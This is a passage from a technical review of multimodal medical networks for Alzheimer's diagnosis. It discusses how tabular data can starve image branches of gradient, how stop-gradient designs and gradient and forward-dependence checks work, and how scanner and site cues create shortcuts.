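With the table, the image score rises from zero to 0.46 at $\tau = 10$, which by itself would give a probability of 0.61. Without the table, it would reach 2.18 in the same time, a probability of 0.90. Training ten times as long with the table raises the image score only to 0.69. The signal never quite reaches zero, but training long enough to make up the difference isn't practical.

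Real networks differ from this model in two important ways. A fusion head with several layers doesn't just add the scores, so the table can also change how strongly the image features affect $f$. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a signal 28 times weaker doesn't necessarily make learning 28 times slower. But this rescaling doesn't change which patients the signal comes from.

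### From gradient starvation to modality laziness

The idea predates its use in medicine. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to describe how, within a single input, the most common features in a dataset can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

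$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens to the weaker of two slightly overlapping features under cross-entropy, in a simplified model of a very wide network. In an example with points on a plane, the network uses both coordinates when no straight line can separate the two classes. After a slight shift makes a straight line possible, it uses only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor the Adam optimizer changed this.

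In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse the branches of a two-input network learn when trained together, an effect they called "modality laziness". They tested each branch with a linear probe, freezing the trained branch and fitting a simple linear classifier to its features. On videos with sound, the picture branch scored 23.2% when trained alone and 15.6% when trained with the sound branch using simple fusion. The sound branch fell much less, from 45.2% to 43.4%. On a set of action videos, a branch that reads motion fell from 75.0% to 48.1%. The deficit appeared with every optimiser they tried.

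Their explanation is close to the derivation above. The easiest features from either input are enough to bring the training error to zero, which leaves nothing for training to correct. This doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on the more informative input. In an artificial three-input experiment in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), the branch with access to about 99% of the data scored only 2.6% in the joint network, compared with 74.4% for a separate network. The other two branches also did badly. The joint network had apparently reached zero training loss before any branch had learned useful features.

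### Measuring the two losses in a medical network

In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded each loss while fine-tuning a vision-language model on two diagnostic tasks. One was to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina paired with clinical notes, and the other was to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays paired with radiology reports. Each task had 7,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases. The notes and reports take the place of the table here, and the researchers first removed from them words and sentences that gave away the diagnosis.

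Standard training used only the fused loss. By the end, that loss had fallen to 0.026, but the loss for predictions from the image alone was still 0.774. Predicting 50% for every case gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so the image-only predictions were worse than this constant guess.

That second number may not reflect the quality of the image branch. The fused prediction came from the language model's "yes" and "no" outputs, but the image prediction came from a separate head. The fused loss doesn't train that head, and the paper doesn't describe how the standard network got a trained one. An untrained head would produce a high loss even on top of a good image branch.

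UniMod's remedy is to give each input its own loss as well as the fused one:

$$L = L_{\text{fused}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

In the two-class example, the image loss depends only on $a_I$, so it sends a signal of −0.5 whatever the table score is. With a table score of 4, the total rises from −0.018 to −0.518. On the glaucoma data, the three losses ended at 0.415 for the fused prediction, 0.612 for the image and 0.412 for the text. These are the AUCs on glaucoma test cases:

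| Inputs at test time | Standard training | UniMod | Separate network trained on that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.716 | 0.850 | – |
| Text only | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| Image only | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.734 |

With its own loss, the image branch performed as well as a network trained on images alone, and the fused score was higher than either input could achieve by itself. UniMod also adds losses that align the image and text features, so the individual losses don't account for all of the improvement, although Gu, Lin and colleagues report that the individual losses helped most.

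A strong text shortcut can't fully explain the standard network's problem. In the same table, that network scored 0.703 with the text alone, far below the 0.814 of a network trained on text. If the fused loss of 0.026 comes from this task, the standard network gave the right answer a typical probability of 97% by the end of training. Its test AUC was only 0.716, so it had probably memorised many training cases. Memorising removes the shared error as effectively as a real diagnostic cue does, so it leaves the image branch just as little to learn from.

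On the chest X-rays, the standard network had an AUC of 0.91 from the text and 0.33 from the image, a gap of 0.58. UniMod reduced the gap to 0.06. The original gap probably overstates how little the image branch had learned, because an AUC of 0.33 on 2,000 cases is too far below 0.5 to be chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.67, so the image features evidently carried some information about the disease, but the head used it to rank cases in the wrong direction.

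The improved image branch made little difference to the X-ray diagnosis. UniMod's fused AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.961 for the network trained on reports alone.

### One image branch, two different tables

The most direct evidence from Alzheimer's disease comes from Nicolae and Mocanu, who changed the table during training and then tested the image branch without any table. They used the 1,075 ADNI-1 scans and first ranked the available variables by how closely they overlap with the diagnosis:

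| Variables | Leakage risk |
|---|---|
| Cognitive scores: summed CDR, MMSE, the ADAS cognitive scale, word-list recall | High |
| Amyloid and tau proteins in spinal fluid | Medium |
| PET measures of glucose use and amyloid | Medium |
| Volumes of the whole brain, hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and middle temporal gyrus | Low |
| Age and the APOE4 risk gene | Low |

They trained networks with the cognitive scores and with the brain volumes, the groups they considered furthest apart. The spinal fluid measures were available in only about 14% of the table's rows, so using them would have required filling in most of the values.

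Training had two phases. For the first 8 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the only loss was a contrastive one, which pulls a scan's feature vector towards the vector for the same patient's table and pushes it away from other patients' tables. For the next 20 to 25 epochs, they combined three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{fused}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The architecture, training schedule and patients were the same in both runs. These are the numbers of correct answers:

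| Test | Trained with cognitive scores | Trained with brain volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion head, three diagnoses | 55 of 63 (87.3%) | 46 of 63 (73.0%) |
| Fusion head, MCI against normal | 35 of 42 (83.3%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) |
| Image-only head, MCI against normal | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 31 of 42 (73.8%) |

Training with the cognitive scores produced a better fused model but a worse image branch. The image-only head receives no table at inference, so the scores can only have affected its answers through training, by helping to shape the image branch's weights. Blanking the table after training can't undo that effect.

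How they did it is less clear. Nicolae and Mocanu suggest that cognitive scores have no spatial structure for the image branch to match, and that the fusion head can solve the task from those scores alone, so training does little to make the image branch learn about shrinkage. The second suggestion is the starvation argument, which applies only to the fused loss, one of the three. The image-only head had its own loss in both runs, and that loss doesn't include the table. By the earlier derivation, it should have kept sending the image branch a strong signal, as it did in UniMod. Starvation therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the contrastive loss is a more likely cause. It was the only loss in the first phase, and it continued to pull the image features towards the table in the second.

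The result may instead mean that the brain volumes helped, not that the cognitive scores did harm. Software measures those volumes on MRI, so matching a scan to them trains the image branch to estimate the size of the hippocampus, which is useful for this diagnosis. Telling the two explanations apart requires a third network trained to distinguish MCI from normal using scans alone. The study reports an image-only model for the three-way task but not for this one.

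The sample is also small, at 42 scans. The difference is nine scans, each network was trained only once, and the two confidence intervals overlap between 58.9% and 66.6%. Nicolae and Mocanu give a p-value of about 0.04 from a test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. The usual correction for small samples raises it to 0.07. McNemar's paired test would be more suitable because both heads classified the same scans, but its p-value depends on how many scans only one head classified correctly. It could be 0.004 if there were 9 such scans, or 0.08 if there were 21. Repeating both runs with several random starting points would be more informative than any further analysis of these 42 scans.

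How much a table starves the image branch depends on how quickly and accurately it predicts the label, for whatever reason, so the leakage ranking doesn't measure this effect. A blood test that detected Alzheimer's disease perfectly would involve no leakage, yet it would leave the image branch with almost no error to learn from.

### Training the branches apart

A second kind of scan can have the same effect as a table. In *UniCross*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied MRI together with FDG-PET, which is usually the stronger input. They describe modality laziness as a model's tendency to depend on the dominant input and learn too little from the weaker one, and they attribute this to the single loss that both branches share in ordinary joint training.

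Their method removes that shared loss. In the first stage, each branch has its own classifier and its own loss, and the branches are not fused. A further classifier, which takes features from either branch, encourages the two to represent patients similarly. A contrastive loss also pulls together the features of patients with the same diagnosis, more strongly if they are alike in age, sex and education. In the second stage, the researchers freeze both branches and train one layer to combine their features, so errors in the fused prediction cannot change either branch.

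They tested the method on ADNI, using five splits of the data. Linear probes of each branch gave these accuracies for Alzheimer's disease against normal:

| Training method | MRI branch | PET branch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch alone | 80.7% | 90.1% | – |
| Joint, features joined end to end | 78.8% | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| Joint, features added | 78.5% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Joint, gated fusion | 74.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
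| Joint, FiLM (one input rescales the other's features) | 82.4% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| UniCross | 83.7% | 92.1% | 93.6% |

Gated fusion fits the description of laziness well, because the MRI branch lost more than six points and the PET branch lost nothing. The evidence from the other methods is weaker. When the features were joined, the MRI branch lost two points, about the size of the variation between splits, and the PET branch lost nearly as much. With FiLM, the stronger input's branch got worse instead.

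In the published reviews of *UniCross*, one reviewer recommended rejection for related reasons. The reviewer argued that inputs naturally differ in how much they reveal about a disease, so unequal performance isn't laziness, and that a drop in one branch doesn't prove that the network relies too much on the other. The reviewer pointed to the network with joined features, in which both branches got worse but the fused result was better than with several other methods. The probe can't show whether that network is lazy about both inputs or neither, because it measures the information in a branch's features and not whether the fusion head uses them. Another reviewer asked the researchers to inspect the fusion layer's weights for that reason, and they left it for future work.

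The reviewers also raised the lack of statistical tests and a possible unfair advantage, since UniCross used age, sex and education while the methods it was compared with may not have. Yin and colleagues replied that their network doesn't use those variables at inference. This doesn't answer the objection, because data used only in training can still change what a branch learns. Their ablation is a better reply. Without the loss that uses the patient data, accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the 91.6% for joined features, though the difference is again smaller than the variation between splits. Two of the three senior reviewers who made the final recommendations favoured acceptance.

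### When a weak image branch is the right solution

A poorly trained image branch may not be a defect if the table is a legitimate input and already contains nearly everything needed for the diagnosis. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting, as long as the dominant feature remains reliable in new data.

Cognitive scores can be nearly sufficient for predicting dementia. Choe (2026), in *Standardized Comparison of Clinical, Cognitive, Genetic, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers*, predicted which of 2,430 ADNI participants with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia within two years. Age, sex and three cognitive tests gave an AUC of 0.918. Replacing the tests with MRI volumes gave 0.836, and combining all the data, including PET, genes and spinal fluid, gave 0.933. In a network that also receives these cognitive scores, even an excellent image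 branch could add very little. The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and it used measured volumes instead of raw scans, which may contain more information.

Forcing an image branch to contribute can also make a network worse. Peng and colleagues proposed slowing the learning of whichever branch is ahead. If the average probability of the right class, computed from each branch's score, is $\rho$ times higher for the leading branch than for the other, they multiply the leading branch's gradient by $1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The shared error then shrinks more slowly, which gives the slower branch time to learn. In the *UniMod* comparison, this method reached an AUC of 0.835 on the glaucoma task, against 0.716 for standard training. On the chest X-rays it reached 0.918, well below the 0.961 from reports alone.

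Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue that equal influence is the wrong target. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the combination that varies least weights each one by the inverse of its variance:

$$\frac{w_I}{w_T} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a_T)}{\mathrm{Var}(a_I)}$$

If the two scores are weighted by the inverse of their variance, an image score with nine times the variance of the table score should get a tenth of the total weight. In a network that recognises emotions from video clips, multiplying the gradient of the better-performing sound branch by five should have made the imbalance worse, but accuracy rose.

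In a later paper, *PDMP*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that equalising the two inputs improved results on those clips but harmed them on another dataset. The best setting for the emotion clips now favoured the pictures, because a network trained on pictures alone outperformed one trained on sound alone. The two papers therefore recommend boosting different branches on the same data. They agree that equal influence isn't optimal, but neither gives a dependable way to tell which input should have more influence. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) adds that when a weak input is pushed to contribute equally, its branch may start fitting noise that the stronger input left unexplained.

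These arguments concern how much weight the scan should have in the final decision. A network can give the scan little weight and still have a well-trained image branch. Wei and colleagues reject the goal of balance, but their 2025 method includes a separate loss for each input, much as UniMod does. A scan with a small average weight can still matter for the few patients whose test scores are misleading.

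Du and colleagues use a comparison that can help show whether a network is wasting image information or sensibly relying more on the table. They train each branch separately, freeze both, and train only a linear classifier on the combined features. If an Alzheimer's network built this way beats the jointly trained one, joint training was probably wasting information from the scan. If it does no better than a good table-only baseline, the weak image branch probably reduced accuracy only slightly on those patients.

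## How is gradient flow between branches blocked and checked, and what does a pass prove?

Du and colleagues kept their two branches apart by training them in separate runs. A stop-gradient achieves much the same thing inside a single network. It passes a feature vector forward unchanged, so later layers can use it, but lets no training signal back through. For a vector $z$, the usual notation is

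$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{sg}(z) = z, \qquad \text{backward: } \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(z)}{\partial z} = 0$$

The operation that blocks gradient flow returns its input unchanged, so its true derivative is one, but it instructs the software to use zero instead. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along each path from the loss to a weight, so a zero on a path removes that path's contribution to the weight's gradient. The neural network library PyTorch calls this operation "detach".

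Detaching a vector stops the gradient at that point, whereas a frozen layer keeps its own weights fixed but still passes the gradient back to earlier layers. *M2PFN* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference. Its two branches turn an MRI scan and a table into features, which are fed to TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN's weights stay frozen, but the gradient of the diagnostic loss passes back through it and trains both branches. Detaching TabPFN's input would have prevented that loss from training either branch.

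### Which branch does the block protect?

In the additive head described earlier, the score is $f = a_T + a_I$. If a programmer detaches the table features, the fused loss trains the image branch but not the table branch. The table can still shrink the image branch's training signal, because the image score receives the signal $\sigma(a_T + a_I) - y$ and detaching leaves the value of $a_T$ unchanged. For a patient with Alzheimer's disease, a table score of 4 and an image score of 0, the signal is −0.018 with or without the block.

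To protect the image branch, the programmer has to detach the image features from the fused loss and give the image branch a loss of its own. The order of training matters in a similar way:

| Design | What the fused loss trains | Can a good table weaken the image branch's signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Detach the table features | Fusion head and image branch | Yes |
| Detach the image features, with a separate image loss | Fusion head and table branch | Not through the fused loss |
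| Detach both, with a separate loss for each | Fusion head only | Not through the fused loss |
| Train the table branch first, then freeze it | Fusion head and image branch | Yes, from the first step |
| Train the image branch first, then freeze it | Fusion head and table branch | No |

Unlike joint training, freezing a well-trained table branch stops it from learning to correct the remaining errors. But that helps little if few errors remain.

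### A separate loss for each branch

Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, detach both branches. (This is a different paper from the two by the same group on whether inputs should have equal influence.) With $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the two feature vectors and $g$ for the fusion head, the three losses are

$$L_I = L\big(g(f_I, 0), y\big), \qquad L_T = L\big(g(0, f_T), y\big), \qquad L_F = L\big(g(\mathrm{sg}(f_I), \mathrm{sg}(f_T)), y\big)$$

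Each training step has two backward passes. The software first backpropagates $L_I$ and $L_T$ into the branches and clears the gradients they leave in the fusion head. It then backpropagates $L_F$, whose gradients can reach only the fusion head, and updates all the weights.

They tested the method on video clips of actors expressing six emotions:

| Training method | Sound branch | Picture branch | Both |
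|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch alone | 62.2% | 68.2% | – |
| Ordinary joint training | 59.6% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Disentangled gradient learning | 63.1% | 69.1% | 77.5% |

Ordinary joint training did worse than training on images alone, while the new method beat both single-input networks by a wide margin. Blocking gradients accounts for only part of that margin, since G-Blending, an older method that adds separate losses without blocking anything, reached 69.2%. Blocking only the fused loss from reaching the branches gave 73.3%, and blocking only the separate losses from reaching the fusion head gave 74.2%.

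Some of the gain also comes from a multiplier on the branch losses. Wei and colleagues set it to 4, which in their optimiser has nearly the same effect as quadrupling the branches' learning rate. With a multiplier of 1, their method scored 73.4% and G-Blending 67.9%. This comparison is probably fairer, because there was no validation set and the researchers apparently chose the multiplier using test results.

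Hasny, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *No Data?*, brought disentangled gradient learning into medicine. Their network combines heart MRI with a table of up to 129 variables from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each branch has its own prediction head, so the branch's loss doesn't pass through the fusion head. They removed one component of their method at a time and averaged the results over tests with between 0% and 100% of the table available. Without disentangled gradient learning, the AUC for coronary artery disease fell only from 0.849 to 0.845, while the average error in predicting body mass index rose more, from 1.69 to 1.98.

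A second set of runs makes that larger difference hard to interpret. With the pretrained branches frozen, removing the method still raised the error from 1.51 to 1.87. The blocks had no branch weights to protect in those runs, so at least some of the benefit must have another source, perhaps the added heads or chance variation between runs.

### Training the easy part first

Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, give the clearest example of training in stages. They worked with whole-slide images, which are very large photographs of tissue that software cuts into thousands of patches. A network can predict many diagnoses from the kinds of tissue in a slide, but others also depend on how the tissue is arranged. For example, pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. When Li and Su shuffled the positions of the patches, several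 networks designed to use the arrangement kept almost the same AUC.

Their own network has one stream for composition and one for arrangement. They train the composition stream first, freeze it, and then train the arrangement stream on the combined score:

$$f = \mathrm{sg}(f_{\text{composition}}) + f_{\text{arrangement}}$$

In an artificial test, every example contained the same handwritten digits, and the label depended only on whether five of them formed a tight cluster. Training both streams together gave an AUC of 0.684, and training them in stages gave 0.987. Composition carried no information about the label, so a strong link between the two can't explain the joint network's lower AUC. Li and Su suggest that the network instead fitted meaningless patterns in the training set, which would reduce the training error just as memorising does.

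The stop-gradient can't explain the whole improvement. The second stage also has an extra loss, which penalises the arrangement stream if its features stay similar after the patches are shuffled. On prostate slides, staged training with this loss had an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.930 for joint training and 0.935 for joint training with a different learning rate for each stream. Without the extra loss, the staged network scored 0.915, lower than joint training. In the recorded gradients, the signal to the arrangement stream recovered after the composition stream was frozen, but faded again without the extra loss.

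### A frozen table predictor with a learned gate

Zhong and colleagues used a frozen table predictor for Alzheimer's disease. One part of their network predicts from the scan and the table together, giving the probabilities $p_{\text{both}}$. A second, frozen copy of TabPFN predicts from the table alone, giving $p_{\text{table}}$. A single learned number $\alpha$, the gate, mixes them:

$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{both}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{table}}$$

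The gate starts at 0.5 and is the same for every patient. The table has 172 variables and no cognitive tests. These are the results for three diagnoses on 351 people from ADNI:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MRI only (3D ResNet) | 46.9% | 0.697 |
| Table only (TabPFN) | 61.6% | 0.788 |
| M2PFN without the frozen table predictor | 63.0% | 0.793 |
| M2PFN | 67.2% | 0.822 |

Freezing creates a problem because TabPFN predicts by comparing a patient with labelled examples. If a training patient's own label were among those examples, TabPFN would look far too accurate on that patient and leave too little error for the rest of the network to learn from. The researchers therefore divided the training patients into five groups and predicted each group using only the other four as labelled examples.

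Even then, the frozen predictor weakens the signal. Let $q$ be the probability that the part using both inputs gives the right diagnosis, and $r$ the table predictor's probability for it. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the first part's score for the right diagnosis gives

$$-\frac{\alpha\, q(1-q)}{\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $q = \tfrac13$, the signal is −0.51 when the table predictor gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 10%, and −0.18 when it gives 90%. Without the table predictor, it would be −0.67 in both cases. The network therefore learns mostly from patients whom the table predictor gets wrong. This helps if the scan is meant to correct the table predictor's errors, but it is a poor way to train a network to read scans on its own.

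The gate doesn't measure how much the scan matters, because the part that uses both inputs also receives the table. Even with $\alpha$ at 1, the network could predict from the table alone. M2PFN's better scores could come from averaging two predictions based on different processing of the same table, since averaging two models often helps by itself. Training the same network on mismatched scans, as Narazani and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain depends on the patient's own MRI.

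### The gradient check

A stop-gradient on the wrong line of code causes no error message, so testers should confirm that it works. The check takes a few lines:

```
for each loss L:
    for each branch B that L should not train:
        set every gradient to None
        run one training batch and compute L alone
        backpropagate L
        confirm that every weight in B has gradient None or exactly 0

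        remove the block and repeat
        confirm that the weights in B now have nonzero gradients
```

The tester has to backpropagate the losses one at a time. If the tester backpropagates their sum, a branch will receive gradients from the loss that is supposed to train it, and these will hide any gradients from the other losses.

In PyTorch, a weight's gradient is None if backpropagation never reached the weight, which is what a complete block produces. A gradient of zero means that backpropagation did reach the weight but the derivative was zero on this batch. It may not be zero on the next batch, so an unexpected zero needs investigating even though it passes the check.

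The second half of the check is a positive control, in which the tester removes the block and confirms that the gradient returns. If it doesn't, something other than the block was stopping it. Without this control, a tester who misspelled the branch's name and checked an empty list of weights would get a pass.

### Zeros that no block produced

The gradient can be zero without any block if the prediction is saturated. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score above about 17 makes the probability of the right diagnosis round to exactly 1, so the error $\sigma(f) - y$ is exactly zero. A network that has copied the diagnosis from its table can reach that point on a whole batch. The gradient can also be zero if all the inputs to a ReLU step are negative, because the step then outputs zero and passes nothing back.

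Untrained weights can also produce a zero gradient when nothing is blocking it. Otapo and colleagues adapt part of their MRI network with LoRA, which leaves a layer as it is and adds a small trainable correction $B(A(x))$. They start $B$ at zero so that training begins from the original network. This makes the gradient for $A$ exactly zero until the first update changes $B$. A control that checks for a nonzero gradient somewhere in the branch would miss this, because $B$ has one from the start. Testers should therefore apply the control to each layer, using a network that has trained for at least a few steps.

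The image branch also receives no gradient from a batch without images. So few of the people studied by Otapo and colleagues had a scan that about half of all batches of eight people drawn at random would contain none. (They balance each batch across the three cohorts, which makes this much less likely.)

Low-precision arithmetic can also round very small gradients to zero. Nicolae and Mocanu found that their contrastive loss stayed at its chance value when they trained with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and they had to compute that loss in 32 bits. They don't say whether rounding caused this. Running the check in full precision on several batches avoids the problem.

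### A network that passes and still ignores the image

A genuine pass shows which loss trains which branch. It doesn't show which input the diagnosis depends on, because a fusion head can still use features that reach it through a stop-gradient.

In a small example, each branch outputs one number and has its own loss, and the fusion head receives both numbers detached. After training, the head's score is $0.1 f_I + 4 f_T$, where a positive score means Alzheimer's disease. A blank image gives $f_I = 0$.

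| Person | Diagnosis | $f_I$ | $f_T$ | Score | Score with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Normal | −1 | −1 | −4.1 | −4 |
| P2 | Normal | +1 | −1 | −3.9 | −4 |
| P3 | Alzheimer's | +1 | +1 | +4.1 | +4 |
| P4 | Alzheimer's | +1 | +1 | +4.1 | +4 |

The gradient check passes because no gradient from the fused loss reaches either branch. The positive control also passes, because gradient reaches both features once the blocks are removed. For P2, whose predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease is 0.020, the table feature then receives a signal of $4 \times 0.020 \approx 0.079$ (calculated from the unrounded probability) and the image feature receives 0.002. Yet the scan never affects a diagnosis. Swapping one person's scan for another's changes the score by at most 0.2, and changing a diagnosis would take at least 3.9. The image branch has learned something useful, since $f_I$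 alone would classify three of the four people correctly, but the fusion head hardly uses it.

Blocking the gradient protects the image branch, but the fused loss still trains the fusion head's weights. If the tabular data predict the label well, the weight on $f_I$ can receive too little gradient, just as an unprotected image branch can, and the head may make little use of the image features.

Conversely, an ordinary joint network with no gradient blocks fails the check but may still rely entirely on the scan if its tabular data is uninformative.

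### Gradients used for heat maps

Stop-gradients can also mislead a tester who uses gradients to explain predictions. Many explanation methods differentiate a network's output with respect to its inputs. If the table features pass through a stop-gradient, the computed derivative with respect to the table is zero. In the example above, such a method would give the table no importance, although the table determines every prediction. Removing the stop-gradients from the trained network before using these methods avoids this error and doesn't change the network's predictions.

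The term "gradient isolation" sometimes refers to a way of explaining a model's predictions rather than a way of training it. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), Nguezet, Fute and colleagues use a network that classifies brain tumours into three types and outlines the tumour on the scan. Two of their three heat-map methods use gradients, which they compute from the classification output alone so that the maps explain the tumour type without mixing in the outline.

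This makes the map measure the right thing, but it doesn't separate the two tasks during training. Both heads share one encoder, which was trained on the sum of a classification loss and an outlining loss. Nguezet and colleagues did this deliberately so that the encoder would learn from the outlines where tumours are. A map that highlights the tumour may therefore partly reflect the outlines people drew for training, and a network trained on diagnoses alone might highlight something else.

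The maps matched the tumours only roughly. The best method averaged an overlap of 0.384 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the researchers used the true outline to choose the most favourable cut-off for each test image.

### Changing the table and watching the output

To find out whether an input can affect an output, a tester has to change the input. For an image-only head, the forward-dependence test goes like this:

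1. Switch off all randomness and run the network twice on the same data, to confirm that the output repeats exactly.
2. Keep each patient's scan and replace the table, first with another patient's, then with extreme values, and then with every value missing.
3. Confirm that the image-only head's output is identical each time.
4. As a positive control, confirm that the table branch's own features did change.

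Blanking the images fed to an image-only head can also expose a hidden path from the tabular data to that head, but the forward-dependence test has the advantage of using real scans.

Otapo and colleagues apply the same idea to time. Their network makes a prediction at every clinic visit, and that prediction must not use information from later visits. For 40 randomly chosen people in each fold, they delete the later visits and confirm that no earlier output changes by more than 0.001. They also recalculate the input variables for 60 people after the same deletion and require them to be identical. This second check can catch mistakes made before the data reach the network, such as filling in a missing test score with one from a later visit, which a gradient check would miss.

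The forward and gradient tests are independent of each other, and a network can pass either one alone:

| | Output unaffected by the table | Output affected by the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Fused loss can't reach the image branch** | Image-only head with a protected image branch | Fusion head with both inputs detached |
| **Fused loss trains the image branch** | Image-only head on an ordinary joint network | Ordinary fusion head |

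The extra MRI head in Otapo and colleagues' network belongs at the bottom left. It receives only MRI features, so it should pass the forward test. But the losses for the combined predictions also train the last two blocks of the MRI encoder, so the head's accuracy doesn't measure how well it would perform if the network were trained on the scans alone.

### How the table can still shape the image branch

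Even a correct pass on every loss that the tester tried doesn't prove that the table had no influence on the image branch.

Shared layers are one way the table can weaken the image branch's training without sending it any gradient. Wei and colleagues send the image branch's own loss through the same fusion head that the fused loss trains. In the four-person example, that head would multiply the image branch's signal by its weight on $f_I$, which is only 0.1 because the table predicts so well. The image branches in Wei and colleagues' experiments still learned well, but none of those tasks had an input as close to the label as a cognitive test score is. A separate head for each branch, as in the network of Hasny and colleagues, prevents the table from weakening the image branch in this way.

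The table can also influence the MRI encoder through an alignment loss that the tester forgot to include. M2PFN has such a loss, which pulls the average MRI features for each diagnosis towards the average table features. A tester who examined only the frozen table predictor would find it isolated, even though the alignment loss was using the table to train the MRI encoder. Detaching the table features inside that loss wouldn't solve this, because the MRI features would still move towards them. The two image-only heads of Nicolae and Mocanu suggest that the effect may be large.

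The table may also have shaped the image branch in an earlier training stage. Hasny and colleagues first train their branches to match each heart scan with the same person's table. At that stage, the table includes body mass index and the diagnosis codes for angina and heart attack, which they later use as labels and leave out of the inputs. This is a legitimate way to build a good predictor if the test patients are excluded. But a gradient check on the later stage would pass without detecting any influence from the earlier one.

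Choosing when to stop training also passes information between branches. Otapo and colleagues keep the weights from the epoch with the best combined score, which weights diagnosis at 35%, the forecast of decline at 45%, and predictions of MMSE and other illnesses at 10% each. The MRI input barely changes their diagnostic AUC, so the clinical data largely determine which version of the MRI branch is kept. The choice is among at most 25 epochs, so it conveys far less information than a gradient would, but it can end training before a slow image branch has finished learning.

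Gradient clipping also links the branches. To keep training stable, Otapo and colleagues scale down all the gradients together when their combined size exceeds 0.5. Suppose the image branch's gradient has a size of 0.3. If the rest of the network's gradient has a size of 0.4, the combined size is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ and nothing changes. If the rest grows to 1.2, the combined size is 1.24, and clipping reduces the image branch's gradient from 0.3 to 0.12. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, partly compensates by rescaling each weight's gradient. Clipping each branch separately would remove the link.

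Finally, weights can move even when their gradient is zero. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the next one. With the usual fraction of 0.9, a branch will move a further nine times the length of its last step after its gradient drops to zero. Weight decay also keeps shrinking the weights at each step. With the settings that Wei and colleagues started from, it would shrink idle weights by about 0.2% per thousand steps, a negligible amount, but other settings can shrink them much faster. PyTorch's standard optimisers skip a weight whose gradient is None but not one whose gradient is zero, which is another reason to tell the two apart.

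Batch normalisation can also change a frozen branch, because its running averages are not trained weights and update whenever data pass through the network in training mode. Otapo and colleagues avoid this by freezing the averages along with the weights in the first four blocks of their MRI network. The simplest way to catch all of these changes is to copy everything stored in the branch, run one complete training step on the loss in question, and compare the branch with the copy.

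### Running both kinds of test on one network

Medical papers that report both a blank-image test and a gradient check are hard to find. Otapo and colleagues come close: they compare performance with and without the MRI input and check every model they train for leakage. Those checks cover how patients are split, the input variables and the effect of later visits, but not gradient flow between branches.

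Li and Su report evidence of both kinds, though for two streams that process the same tissue slide. They shuffle the patches to see whether the arrangement affects the predictions, and they record how much gradient reaches the arrangement stream during training. Their network responds to shuffling more than its rivals do, but this is weak evidence because the extra loss trained it to respond to that change. Its higher AUC on the artificial task is more convincing, since a network can't do well there without using the arrangement.

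## If the image matters, is the model reading the disease?

A network can rely on the scan and pass every gradient check while recognising only the scanner that produced it. Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 scans. At the first, 90 of the patients have Alzheimer's disease, and at the second only 10 do. A network that answers "Alzheimer's" whenever it recognises the first hospital's scanner is right for 180 of the 200 patients. With blank images, its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. When patients with different diagnoses swap scans, it falls to about 10%, because each scan still carries traces of its hospital. A tester would correctly conclude from these drops that the network follows the image closely.

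Blanking the image can't expose this fault because it removes the shrunken hippocampus, the scanner's traces, the shape of the head and any marks left by preprocessing software all at once. The tester has to change one of these while keeping the others, or hold one constant. Here, scoring each hospital separately would be enough, because the network gives everyone at a hospital the same answer, so its balanced accuracy within either one is 50%.

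### Scanner and site

Real scans contain a good deal of information about where they were taken. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (2023), Souza, Wilms and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 41 sites each of 1,880 T1 scans came from. The scans were of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers. The network was right 85% of the time, both before and after the researchers adjusted every scan's brightness distribution to match a reference.

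To remove brightness altogether, they then replaced each scan with a map of how its local volumes differed from those of a standard brain. The network still identified the site with 54% accuracy. As a control, they randomly assigned the scans to ten invented sites, and accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of guessing.

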